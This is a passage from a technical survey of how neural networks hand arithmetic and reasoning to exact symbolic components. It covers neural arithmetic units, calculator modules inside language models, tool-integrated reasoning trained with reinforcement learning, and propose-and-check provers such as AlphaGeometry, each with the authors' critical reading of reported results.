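where *A*ₖ is a fixed operation, πₖ is its probability, and *u* and *v* are the operands. Training on the final answer can then adjust the probabilities. But the result is exact only if one operation has all the probability. With operands 6 and 3, a network that is 90% sure of addition and gives subtraction the other 10% gets 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4, which is neither the sum nor the difference.

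Neural arithmetic modules build this kind of choice into a layer of a network. The first was the neural arithmetic logic unit, which Trask and colleagues introduced in 2018. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, describe its two branches and the gate between them:

- Addition and subtraction: *a* = Σ *W*ᵢ*x*ᵢ
- Multiplication and division: *m* = exp(Σ *W*ᵢ ln(|*x*ᵢ| + ε))
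- Output: *y* = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *m*

The unit's design pushes each weight *W*ᵢ toward 1, 0 or −1. The gate *g* lies between 0 and 1, and the small constant ε keeps the logarithm defined at zero. With inputs 6 and 3 and weights 1 and −1, the first branch gives 6 − 3 = 3 and the second gives 6 / 3 = 2. The unit subtracts if the gate is 1 and divides if it is 0. If training leaves the gate at 0.5, the unit outputs the average of the two results, 2.5.

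Training often leaves the gate or the weights at the wrong values. One reason is that the gate depends on the inputs, so a setting that opens it for (2, 2) closes it for (−2, −2), even if the task is addition in both cases. The logarithm also discards minus signs. Partly settled weights can fit the training range well and still fail outside it, although the module is meant to work there too.

Later designs avoided part of the problem by removing the choice. The neural addition unit only adds and subtracts, and the neural multiplication unit only multiplies. The multiplication unit computes the product of the terms *W*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + 1 − *W*ᵢ. A weight of 1 includes an input in the product, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1, which leaves the product unchanged.

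Mistry and colleagues tested the modules on single operations with two inputs. They used nine training ranges, with 25 runs for each, and tested on numbers outside the training range. The addition unit succeeded in every run for both addition and subtraction. No module solved division on all nine ranges, and the original unit did not solve it on any. When they added eight irrelevant inputs, the addition unit also failed on some ranges, such as 1.1 to 1.2. The unit did not have to choose an operation, so it failed because it could not find the right operands.

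A trained module also computes the same expression for every input, so it is better suited to learning a fixed but unknown formula, such as a physical law, than to answering questions that each need a different calculation.

### Routing each step of a program

*A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (Silva, 2026) describes a router that chooses an operation at every step of a simulated processor. The processor stores its state in registers, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each instruction gives an operation, two source registers and a destination. The router assigns probabilities to eight fixed operations, including addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the system writes the result only to the destination register.

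Silva trained the router with soft choices and tested it with hard ones, so blended results could not accumulate during a test. The training data included the correct operation and register values at every step. The operation labels were necessary because register values cannot always identify the operation, since AND and multiplication, for example, compute the same function in this simulation.

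After training on programs of 10 to 60 instructions, the system matched the reference processor exactly on programs of up to 1,000 instructions. This test is demanding because a router that was right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. In a second version, Silva rounded each result to eight bits. In the main training run, the system still chose the right operation at every step, but errors on the longest programs in two other runs lowered the average to 98.7%. The register values drifted slightly from those of the exact processor. In separate tests against a reference that rounded in the same way, there was no difference.

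However, the router receives the name of the operation as part of its input, so the test shows that the system can carry out instructions reliably, not that it can work out which operation a problem needs. Silva also designed tasks that hide the operation's name and require values from earlier steps, and the system had limited success on them. Exact operations also did not guarantee that the system would work on programs of any length. A version with wider registers, trained on programs of at most 40 instructions, was exact up to about 400 instructions and then diverged. Training on longer programs removed this limit.

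### Reading the choice from a language model

Language models usually call a calculator by writing out the call or some code. A model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer, may already contain enough information to choose the calculation. Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues (2024), in *OccamLLM*, used these vectors to control a symbolic component without changing the weights of the language model, Llama 3. Their system does the following before each new token:

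1. A small trained network turns the hidden states into probabilities over ten operations, from addition to cosine.
2. A conventional parser takes the most recent numbers in the text as operands.
3. The symbolic component applies the most probable operation.
4. A second trained network, the switch, decides whether to insert the result or let the language model write the next token as usual.

In one word problem, a boy has 29 video games, 8 of which are broken, and sells the rest for $73.57 each. Llama 3 8B reasoned correctly but gave 21 × 73.57 as 1,549.17. With the calculator, it wrote almost the same explanation and gave the correct product, 1,544.97.

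To train the first network, Dugan and colleagues sampled operations from its probabilities, ran them, and gave a reward *R* of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The loss is

*L* = −Σ *R* log *p* / Σ *R*, taken over the sampled operations,

where *p* is the probability of each one. With enough samples, this loss has the same gradient as the one that Andor and colleagues used, but sampling replaces the complete list of derivations. The switch needed more detailed labels, marking for each token whether the calculator should take over. Dugan and colleagues generated most of these from templates and wrote others by hand.

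Dugan and colleagues' system solved all 9,000 problems in a test of single operations, including arithmetic on seven-digit numbers. It gave each result in one step, while GPT-4o with a code interpreter missed 3 of 1,800 problems and needed more than 54 tokens per answer on average. Without the interpreter, GPT-4o got none of the seven-digit products right. That comparison is out of date, since the 2026 models that Mohsenvand tested made no mistakes on products of numbers with up to 20 digits. The saving in tokens is still relevant because, according to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, frontier models use excessive amounts of reasoning text even for basic calculations.

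Longer problems revealed weaknesses in the connection between Llama and the calculator. Llama often writes expressions such as "3 + 5 + 7 =", which need two additions, but the calculator could perform only one operation at a time. Dugan and colleagues therefore trained the switch to leave such expressions to Llama. The switch still called the calculator at the wrong moment on some unfamiliar text, and the 8B system did noticeably worse than Llama alone on two sets of word problems. Llama also sometimes added digits to the end of a correct result. They prevented this by inserting line breaks and a full stop after every number from the calculator.

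Another version has two layers of operations and can calculate an expression such as 2 × 7 + 3/2 in a single step. It was correct on 99.9% of problems with one operation, 98.2% with two and 96.1% with three. Llama 3 8B alone scored 78.1%, 57.8% and 40.2%. The two-layer version's arithmetic was equally exact at every length, so its accuracy fell because it chose the wrong expression more often.

### Learning to extract the operands

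The parser in Dugan and colleagues' system reads numbers perfectly but always takes the latest ones. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, trained their system to find the operands as well. Their module, the Integrated Gated Calculator, has 17 million weights and sits after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose own weights stay fixed. It runs once, when the user's message ends and the model's answer begins:

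1. **Operand extraction.** An attention mechanism finds the relevant tokens. For each digit position in both operands, it outputs probabilities for the ten digits and a blank. It also outputs probabilities for the four basic operations.
2. **Calculation.** The module takes the most probable digits and operation, converts the digits to integers and computes the result. This happens on the GPU, the processor that runs the language model, so no data has to move to another program.
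3. **Gating and re-insertion.** A learned layer turns the digits of the result into changes to the vectors of the answer's tokens. A gate controls the size of each change, and a gate near zero leaves the token as it was.
4. **Output.** The remaining layers of the language model process the changed vectors and generate the answer as text.

Taking the most probable digit blocks the gradient, so errors in the final answer cannot train the extraction step. Dietz and Klakow labelled each training example with its operands and operation, and trained the extraction step on those labels. During training, they also gave the re-insertion step the correct result so it could learn before the extraction step worked. Saldyt and Kambhampati's differentiable lookup tables do not need such labels.

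When Dietz and Klakow lined digits up from the right, as in schoolbook arithmetic, training often failed. Lining them up from the left solved the problem. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The fourth digit from the left is always in the second token, but the token containing the fourth digit from the right depends on the number's length.

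They tested the module on BigBench Arithmetic, which covers the four operations on numbers of up to five digits. For comparison, they trained an add-on of the same size, without a calculator, on the same data. The table also includes PaLM, a much larger Google model that saw a few worked examples in its prompt instead of receiving special training:

| Operation | Integrated Gated Calculator | Same-size add-on | PaLM, 535 billion weights |
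|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Subtraction | 99% | 88% | 96% |
| Multiplication | 99% | 22% | 91% |
| Division | 98% | 75% | 97% |

The comparison with the add-on is fairer, and it shows by far the largest gain in multiplication. The calculator reached this accuracy with only 10,000 training examples. Dietz and Klakow also added a path that let information bypass the calculator, so that the module could be trained from the final answer, but this version was less accurate. They suspect that the bypass learned faster than the rest of the module but generalised poorly.

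Since the calculation is exact, the remaining 1–2% of errors must come from reading the operands or writing the result. Consistent with this, Dietz and Klakow attribute the slightly lower score for division to a difference between the operands in the benchmark and those in their training data. The test problems all had simple wording, such as "What is 324 times 87332?", so the results do not measure how well the module would find operands in a word problem, where its advantage over a parser should be greatest.

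### Rules written into weights and vectors

A programmer can also write the rules for an operation into a network's weights. *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) connected language models to compiled networks, which have the same kind of layers as a language model but get their weights from a program instead of training. For example, a compiled network can check whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. One layer makes every position attend to the whole list, a second step counts the 1s, and a third turns the count into "odd" or "even".

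The combined system compares the language model's probabilities for the next token with the output of the compiled network, which is 1 for one token and 0 for the rest. When the system switches the compiled network on, it always chooses that network's token, because 1 is higher than any probability below 1. Weng and colleagues give the example of 364,425 − 216,582, where a language model might write 148,843 and the compiled network corrects this to 147,843.

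Weng and colleagues tested the compiled network on addition, subtraction and two other tasks with inputs of 1 to 40 digits, and report no errors. A conventional network trained on numbers of 10 to 20 digits became less accurate on both shorter and longer ones. Like a calculator, the compiled network is exact because a person supplied the rule. It needs no outside interpreter and works with language models too small to write code. Someone must still write each rule as a program, although Weng and colleagues had a language model write 20 candidate programs for a new operation and kept those that gave the right outputs on some examples.

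Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, left the operation in ordinary Python and changed the form of the operands. They trained a linear layer to translate a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B into a vector with a known structure. The vector for 842 is

hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2,

where every word and digit stands for a fixed vector and ⊛, called binding, combines two vectors into one of the same length. Binding is approximately reversible. Combining the vector for 842 with the inverse of "hundreds" gives a noisy version of the vector for 8, and the system picks the digit whose vector is most similar. A single vector can hold both operands and the type of problem in this way.

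The problem type determines which Python function runs. Another layer translates the result back into a hidden state, which the system averages with the original, weighting both equally. This layer needed extra training because the language model's later layers normally receive a representation of the question, not of its answer. If the problem type doesn't resemble any in the training data, the system leaves the hidden state unchanged, which protects the model's performance on other tasks.

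Dhanraj and Eliasmith used operands of at most three digits so that each fit in one token. On average, their system solved 24.5 times as many problems as the alternatives, which were step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning with a small number of added weights. A ratio this large requires that an alternative solved about 4% or less of at least some types of problem. The result is impressive for operations such as the greatest common divisor, but it is weak evidence of how the method compares with a strong baseline.

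### What limits a fixed set

The five systems that make a new choice for each problem or step, and leave the operation to fixed code, differ in where the operands come from and in what labels they need:

| System | Source of operands | Operations in one choice | Training labels besides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andor and colleagues | Pointers to numbers in the passage | One or two | None |
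| Silva | Registers that the instruction names | One | Operation and register values at each step |
| Dugan and colleagues | Latest numbers in the text | One, or up to three | When to use the calculator |
| Dietz and Klakow | Learned, digit by digit | One | Operands and operation |
| Dhanraj and Eliasmith | Learned, from one hidden state | One function | Operands and problem type |

The first limit on these networks is their list of operations. On DROP, one missing subtraction made almost 9% of answers impossible to produce. Adding an operation is easy in most of these designs, but somebody has to notice that it is missing. The network cannot express a calculation outside the list, and if it has no way to decline, it will choose the nearest available one.

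Adding steps is harder, because the number of possible expressions multiplies with each one, as the number of operation sequences did for LaSynth's table. Shortlists and sampling make the search manageable but can miss the right expression. Making one choice at a time avoids this growth, but errors build up from step to step.

Once the operation is exact, extracting the operands becomes the main source of error. A pointer or parser copies numbers of any length perfectly, but can only use numbers that appear in the text. A learned extractor is more flexible, but it must get every digit right, so it is more likely to fail on longer numbers, as with the reader of photographed digits. The Integrated Gated Calculator also has a maximum number length, which is fixed before training. Changing how the language model represents numbers might help. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token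 number embeddings* proposes storing each number in a single token as its standard binary floating-point code, so that its digits are no longer spread over several tokens.

Choosing from a short list of operations is more secure than running generated code. Dugan and colleagues point out that code written by a language model may be incorrect or malicious. A network that can only choose among ten arithmetic functions may choose the wrong one, but it cannot take harmful actions such as deleting a file.

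## Networks that write a program or a formal problem for an outside executor

A language model that writes code can request any calculation its programming language can express, so nobody has to list the operations in advance. The executor is a general interpreter, such as Python's, or a solver. This now standard design builds on chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model alternates between writing this reasoning and calling an executor, whose output is added to the text.

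### One exchange from question to answer

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, trained a model with 14 billion weights to work this way and printed one of its solutions. The task is to rearrange nine lettered blocks in three stacks, moving only the top block of a stack each time. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The model reads the question, along with instructions that allow it to write Python scripts. It reasons in words, decides on a depth-first search (which follows one sequence of moves as far as possible before trying another) and writes the script.
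2. When the script is complete, a controlling program stops the model from generating more text.
3. The controlling program runs the script in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. The script exceeds the limit of 60 seconds, so the sandbox ends it.
4. The controlling program adds the error message to the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes each new token.
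5. The model continues from there. It notes that the search was too slow and writes a script for A\*, a search that tries the most promising moves first. This script prints a list of moves.
6. The model writes a third script, which replays the moves to check them and prints "Correct". The model then copies the moves into its final answer.

The controlling program allows at most eight scripts per question. The pause in step 2 is essential because a model that kept writing could make up a plausible output. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, therefore stopped generation after every complete block of code and inserted the real output. Scripts and results are both passed as text, so the model has to write the right script and read the result correctly.

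### A puzzle as a program and as constraints

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo finish a race in three different places. Ana is not first, and Cleo finishes immediately after Ana. A model can hand this puzzle over as an imperative program, which sets out a method for finding the answer:

```python
from itertools import permutations

for ana, ben, cleo in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ana != 1 and cleo == ana + 1:
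        print(ana, ben, cleo)
```

The script tests each of the six possible finishing orders against the clues and prints `2 1 3`, meaning that Ana came second, Ben first and Cleo third. The model supplied the method, and Python carried it out.

A declarative statement gives only the conditions that a solution must satisfy. In MiniZinc, a language for such problems, the model could write:

```
include "alldifferent.mzn";
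var 1..3: ana;
var 1..3: ben;
var 1..3: cleo;
constraint alldifferent([ana, ben, cleo]);
constraint ana != 1;
constraint cleo = ana + 1;
solve satisfy;
```

The solver supplies the method. A typical solver lists the possible places for each runner and crosses out those that break a constraint. Ana can't be first, which leaves second and third. If she were third, Cleo would have to be fourth, and there is no fourth place, so Ana is second, Cleo is third and Ben is first. In harder puzzles, the solver sometimes has to guess a value and go back if the guess leads to a contradiction.

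With 15 runners, the Python loop might have to test up to 1.3 trillion orders, while the MiniZinc version would need only more variables and clues. A model could write a faster search in Python, but it would have to get that search right. The tutorial *Neurosymbolic AI: Solvers and LLMs* (Szeider, 2026) gives the example of finding the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna. The other eight can be visited in 40,320 orders. The model wrote the constraints, and the solver found a 1,564 km tour and proved it was the shortest.

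The way the model states a problem still affects the search. Szeider notes that one extra constraint can cut the solving time from days to seconds by ruling out equivalent arrangements. His system adds constraints one at a time, checks the syntax and types of each, and returns the line and column of any error to the model. This check can't detect a well-formed constraint that misstates the problem.

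Another of Szeider's systems combines the two forms in one loop by writing Python code that builds a set of constraints and passes them to a solver. In one puzzle where letters stood for digits, the 20-digit numbers were too large for the solver, so the model restated the problem with separate variables for the carries, as in schoolbook addition.

### Early methods

Five methods published in 2023 established these forms. In PAL (program-aided language models), the model solves a word problem by writing Python, and the interpreter's output is the answer. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model's role as translating the question into code that a deterministic interpreter then runs. Program of Thoughts works in much the same way, but can also return the result to the model for more reasoning in words. In both methods, the model learned the format mainly from worked examples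 in the prompt.

The other three used declarative statements. Logic-LM chose a solver to suit the type of problem, and sent error messages back to the model so it could correct its translation. SatLM had the model write constraints for a single general solver. LINC had the model translate premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists". A theorem prover then checked whether the conclusion followed. Because any one translation might be wrong, LINC took a majority vote over several. Researchers use the term autoformalisation for translating ordinary language into code or logic that an executor can run.

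### Learning to call tools from rewards

Prompts can show a model how to call a tool, but training can improve its decisions about when to call one and what to ask. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight model in two stages. For the first stage, they took written solutions to maths problems, replaced manual calculations with code and its output, and discarded any solution with a wrong final answer. They then trained the model to imitate the remaining solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

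The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem with a real interpreter and received a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, with no separate reward for code that ran. Training made the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. As with LaSynth's table, no gradient has to pass through the executor.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 40.9% after the first stage to 67.0% after 400 steps of reinforcement learning. Its responses became about 40% shorter, and it called the interpreter earlier. It also began to correct code that had failed, for example because of an undefined function, although Feng and colleagues had included no explicit examples of this. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on a number puzzle raised the average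 number of executable calls per attempt from below one to about one, and accuracy also rose.

This kind of training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. In a common algorithm, GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's reward *r* with the others:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

The advantage *A* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and there is nothing to learn from. Chen, Liu and colleagues calculate that, with rewards of 0 or 1, the average squared difference from the group mean is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*G*), where *p* is the chance of success and *G* is the number of attempts. For five attempts, this average is 0.2 when *p* is 50% but only 0.016 when *p* is 2%.

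In their experiments, training on a single task improved the score by 27.4 points, while training on 107 varied tasks at once improved the average by only 3.3. Many of those tasks were too hard for the model to earn any reward, so the researchers began with the problems that offered the most room for improvement and added the others in stages. This raised the average gain across three model sizes from 3.4 to 9.3 points.

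Rewarding tool use directly can harm training. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) first added a bonus to the reward for writing code early in a response. When every attempt in a group was correct, the attempts differed only in this bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation magnified these differences, so training penalised about half of the correct attempts, and performance collapsed. Lin and Xu then added a small, capped bonus to the advantage instead. The model made its first call about 1,000 tokens into the response rather than about 4,000, and its average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed about the same.

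### Why training usually ignores the tool's output

An attempt that uses tools contains tokens from the model and tokens from the executor. Training normally applies a mask, *m*, which is 1 for the model's tokens and 0 for the executor's:

loss = Σ *m*ₜ*L*ₜ / Σ *m*ₜ,

where *L*ₜ is the loss for token *t*. The model still reads the masked tokens, so it can learn to use the output. Without the mask, however, a correct answer would also reward the model for predicting that output. If a script had just computed 21 × 73.57, training would make the model more likely to write 1,544.97 itself, in place of the executor. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that the model would learn to predict a tool's output as if it had chosen that output.

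The measured effect of the mask varies. In *Search-R1* (2025), a model with access to a search engine answered 43.1% of questions correctly, averaged over seven question sets, when training masked the search results, and about 34.3% when it didn't. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a smaller difference, 36.1% against 34.5%, with another model. In *Tool-Star* (2025), where the model could use several tools, removing the mask made the reward collapse to −1. This evidence comes mostly from search, which returns long passages. The mask may matter less for a calculator, because the model has less text to learn to imitate when the result is a short number.

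Xue and colleagues found that training over several rounds of tool use was unstable even when tool output was masked. Output that looks unlike the model's training text makes the model's next tokens more erratic, and these tokens become input for the following round. The algorithm also multiplies updates by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the ratio is 10, and in failed attempts the ratio has no upper limit. Xue and colleagues stabilised training by discarding every attempt with a round that contained neither a complete block of code nor a final answer.

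Predicting the output may still be useful before reinforcement learning. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions. One version of each model learned to predict only the commands, and the other also learned to predict the terminal's responses. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, with no training on the responses. On 89 new terminal tasks, the four-billion-weight model that had learned to predict responses solved 7.2% in one attempt, compared with 5.6% for the version trained only on commands. The eight-billion-weight model that had learned to predict responses did worse than its commands-only version with one attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

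These results are compatible with the case for masking in reinforcement learning, because imitating a recorded response is different from receiving a reward for it. Zhang and colleagues believe that predicting responses teaches the model what its commands do. But in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), Che, Yan and colleagues used mismatched responses in a related kind of training, and their models still solved a wider range of tasks over many attempts. So some of the benefit may come from the extra training itself. Many responses also contain identifiers and random strings, which *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) treats as noise that can waste the model's capacity.

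### What a tool makes possible

Lin and Xu argue that a model with tools can do things that a text-only model cannot. Their proof concerns trajectories, which are complete responses including any tool output. A model's support is the set of trajectories to which it assigns a probability above zero, and its empirical support is the set to which it assigns a probability of at least some threshold ε.

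Lin and Xu illustrate the argument with a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of *m* bits. The proof uses an idealised version whose outputs really are random, so there is no way to work them out. A model with a tool can call the function, while a text model has to guess. If the two models are otherwise identical, the probabilities of a trajectory *y* that contains the correct hash satisfy

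P(*y*, text only) = P(*y*, with tool) × 2⁻ᵐ.

If the tool model produces *y* half the time and the hash has 256 bits, the text model's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁸. For any ε between these two probabilities, *y* is in the tool model's empirical support but not the text model's. Lin and Xu call this a strict expansion of support.

The result depends on that threshold. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model's standard softmax gives every finite response some positive probability. Without a threshold, the text model's support therefore already includes the correct hash, and the tool only raises that hash's probability from extremely low to high.

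In practice, the threshold depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For an 8-bit hash, the text model above would have *s* = 1/512 and a 39% chance of success in 256 attempts. For a 256-bit hash, its chance in the same number of attempts would be about 10⁻⁷⁵. The expansion matters in practice when the tool raises *s* from far below 1/*n* to near or above it.

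The proof also has a gap. A strict expansion requires the tool model to keep everything in the text model's empirical support, but Lin and Xu show only that the tool model gives those solutions a probability above zero. If the text model writes a solution 1% of the time, the tool model might write it only 0.6% of the time because it often writes code instead. With a support threshold of ε = 0.8%, that solution is in the text model's empirical support but not the tool model's. The theorem needs the assumption that access to the tool doesn't make useful text much less likely.

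Real hash functions are public algorithms, so a text model could in principle carry out their steps in text. For most computations, the tool's main advantage is therefore using less text. Lin and Xu define feasible support as the set of strategies a model can carry out within a budget of *B* tokens, counting the prompt, the model's own text and the tool's input and output. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code. At ten tokens per number, a text model would need 100 million tokens. Under the 16,384-token limit in their experiments, it could check only about 1,600 numbers.

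According to the theorem, there is a problem size at which the tool model has the advantage under every budget. The proof supports only the weaker claim that, for every budget, there is some size beyond which the text model runs out of tokens. For any fixed problem, a large enough budget removes this advantage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that reasoning without tools failed beyond a threshold in its experiments, regardless of model size, but this result could also change with newer models and larger budgets.

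A text solution may also use a shortcut. Adding the numbers from 1 to *N* one by one takes about *N* steps, but the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 takes only a few. Lin and Xu count different algorithms as different strategies, so their theorem covers carrying out a given algorithm, not every way of answering the question. A stronger claim would require proof that every text solution must be long. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves such limits for an idealised network on several tasks, including multiplication and deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s.

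Even a short program can take up a lot of context if its input has to be included. Lin and Xu give the example of solving a system of 1,000 linear equations with a single command. The system has a million coefficients, which would fill the context unless the program could read them from a file or generate them from a rule.

Their experiment supports the practical version of the claim. With 256 attempts at each of 512 hard maths problems, the tool model solved about 79 (15.4%) that the text model did not, and missed about nine (1.8%) that the text model solved. The tool model had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. But similar training without tools does not usually produce a net gain. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the model gained 48 questions and lost 175 after such training.

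In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training by giving a model a search tool before and after reinforcement learning. They allowed 64 attempts with up to five searches each. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that it had failed before training and failed one that it had solved. They interpret this as a real expansion, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence that access to a tool extends what a model can do is therefore much stronger than the evidence that training with the tool extends it further.

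### Time, isolation and retries

Every call interrupts the model, and during training the expensive processors that run it may sit idle. Chen, Liu and colleagues moved code execution to separate machines with 320 ordinary processor cores. They report that this cut training from about 4,500 GPU-hours to 1,845, a reduction of 59%, although they also give the figure as 39%. Feng and colleagues ran many sandboxes in parallel so that a slow script would not delay the others. They also stored the model's internal computations at each pause, so that the model only had to process the new output when it resumed.

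The sandbox takes work to build because generated code can run forever, exhaust memory or damage files. Szeider runs each solver in a separate process with a strict time limit and, for solvers that accept Python code, restricts which libraries the code can load.

Failed runs add to the time and tokens used. *MathConstraint* (2026) replayed recorded attempts at combinatorial problems and cut them off after fewer rounds of tool use. Llama 3.3 70B reached its full accuracy within two rounds, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained much of theirs after the fourth. One of Szeider's systems solved all 101 problems in a constraint puzzle set, using between 1 and 28 calls for each. A problem took about 52 seconds, 37,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. The input is much larger partly because the model receives the whole history again at every step.

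Reasoning without tools can also use many tokens. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Gemini's highest reasoning setting used 21.3 times as many tokens as its lowest and did worse on some tasks. Whether a tool call is worth the added time and tokens depends on the problem. In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured answer quality, delay, token use and number of calls. They found that tools helped more consistently on tasks that depended on looking up information, while models still had trouble turning maths problems into faithful formal statements.

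## Networks that propose steps for a symbolic system to check

An interpreter runs whatever script a model gives it, so a script that solves the wrong problem produces a wrong answer. In a propose-and-check design, the network only suggests steps, and a symbolic system accepts a result only if it follows by fixed rules. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make the system accept a wrong result.

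### The hybrid syllogistic prover

Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, built a system of this kind for syllogisms, which are arguments made of statements of the form "all A are B", "no A are B", "some A are B" or "some A are not B". The system receives a knowledge base of about 40 premises and a hypothesis to prove. Its symbolic prover can chain premises (all robins are birds and all birds are animals, so all robins are animals) or argue by contradiction. For example, the premises might be that all robins are birds and some robins do not migrate, and the hypothesis that some birds do not migrate. The prover assumes that all birds migrate. Then all robins migrate, which contradicts the second premise, so the hypothesis is true.

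The search is slow because the prover doesn't know which premises matter or which contradiction to aim for. With *n* terms, there are up to *n*(*n* − 1) statements of the form "all *a* are *b*" to try at each step of a chain, and each choice leads to more. Two fine-tuned language models narrow the search:

1. One model reads the knowledge base and the hypothesis, and lists the premises that a proof should need.
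2. The other suggests a statement that could produce a contradiction, such as "all robins migrate".
3. The prover searches for a proof from the listed premises only, trying the suggested contradiction first.
4. If it finds no proof, it starts again with the full knowledge base.

A prover is sound if everything it proves follows from the premises, and complete if it can prove everything that follows. The symbolic prover has both properties, and the hybrid keeps them however badly the models perform. A proof from some of the premises is also a proof from all of them, so a shorter list cannot make a false conclusion provable. If the list leaves out a necessary premise, step 3 may fail, but step 4 will find the proof. A useless contradiction changes only the order of the search, because the prover still tries all the others.

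The argument for soundness assumes that the list contains only statements from the knowledge base. But of the lists that left out a necessary premise, 65% to 82%, depending on the model and its training, also included invented statements. The code between the models and the prover must remove these, or the prover could build a valid proof on an invented premise.

Vargas Guzmán and colleagues tested the system on just over 2,000 provable hypotheses. The prover needed about 500,000 steps on its own and about 250 with the models. Models that had seen no short chains in training were less accurate on them. GPT-4o-mini picked exactly the right premises 76% of the time instead of 98%. Even so, the prover needed only about 500 steps with GPT-4o-mini and 1,260 with the smaller FLAN-T5.

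The saving is smaller than it looks. The figures are geometric means, which give little weight to rare but very slow cases. If one problem in twenty fell back to a full search of 500,000 steps, the ordinary average would be at least 25,000. The count also leaves out the time spent running the language models. When a hypothesis does not follow from the premises, the hybrid saves nothing because it must complete the full search before stopping. The baseline was also a basic prover. A chain of "all *a* are *b*" premises is a path through a network of terms, so a standard path-finding algorithm would use each of the 40 premises at most once.

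### AlphaGeometry

Given enough time, the syllogistic prover can find every proof without a network. Geometry is harder, because many proofs need a point that is not in the original diagram. To prove that a triangle with equal sides *AB* and *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*, for instance, a textbook may add the midpoint *D* of *BC*. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match. As *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, purely symbolic deduction cannot introduce new geometric objects. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses a language model to propose them:

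1. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to the facts in the diagram until no new facts appear. The result is the deduction closure, the set of everything the engine can derive. The engine also turns statements about angles and lengths into linear equations and solves these to find further facts.
2. If the closure contains the goal, the engine has a proof and stops.
3. If not, the language model proposes a new point, such as the midpoint of a side.
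4. The engine adds the point and the facts that define it, then computes the closure of the larger diagram. The cycle repeats until the engine reaches the goal or time runs out.

A useless point adds facts that are true but irrelevant. As long as the point exists, adding it cannot let the symbolic system prove a false statement about the original diagram.

The engine also produces the training data. It takes random diagrams, deduces everything it can, and traces each fact back to the points and premises needed to prove it. Some proofs need points that the problem statement doesn't, and these points become examples of useful constructions. The first AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million problems generated this way, none of which came from human-written problems. About 9% of them needed added points.

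In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) gave the language model more information. The first version's model received only the problem statement. The new one also receives the facts the engine has deduced, the further facts it could deduce by assuming the goal, and other facts that hold numerically in the diagram. Only the first group is proved, so the engine cannot use the others as premises, but they can guide the model's proposals.

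The new system solved 42 of the 50 problems that Chervonyi and colleagues formulated from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) geometry questions of 2000 to 2024. Its engine solved 16 without a language model, and the other 26 needed constructions. When the system took only the most probable output of its language models, it solved two of these 26. With 32 varied samples and no further search, it solved nine. Most of the models' proposals were therefore useless, and the design worked because the engine could test a great many of them.

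### How much the network contributed

Researchers have compared several systems on 30 of the olympiad problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| The same engine with fixed rules for adding points | 18 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25, or 24 without a faulty proof |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
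| HAGeo | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 |

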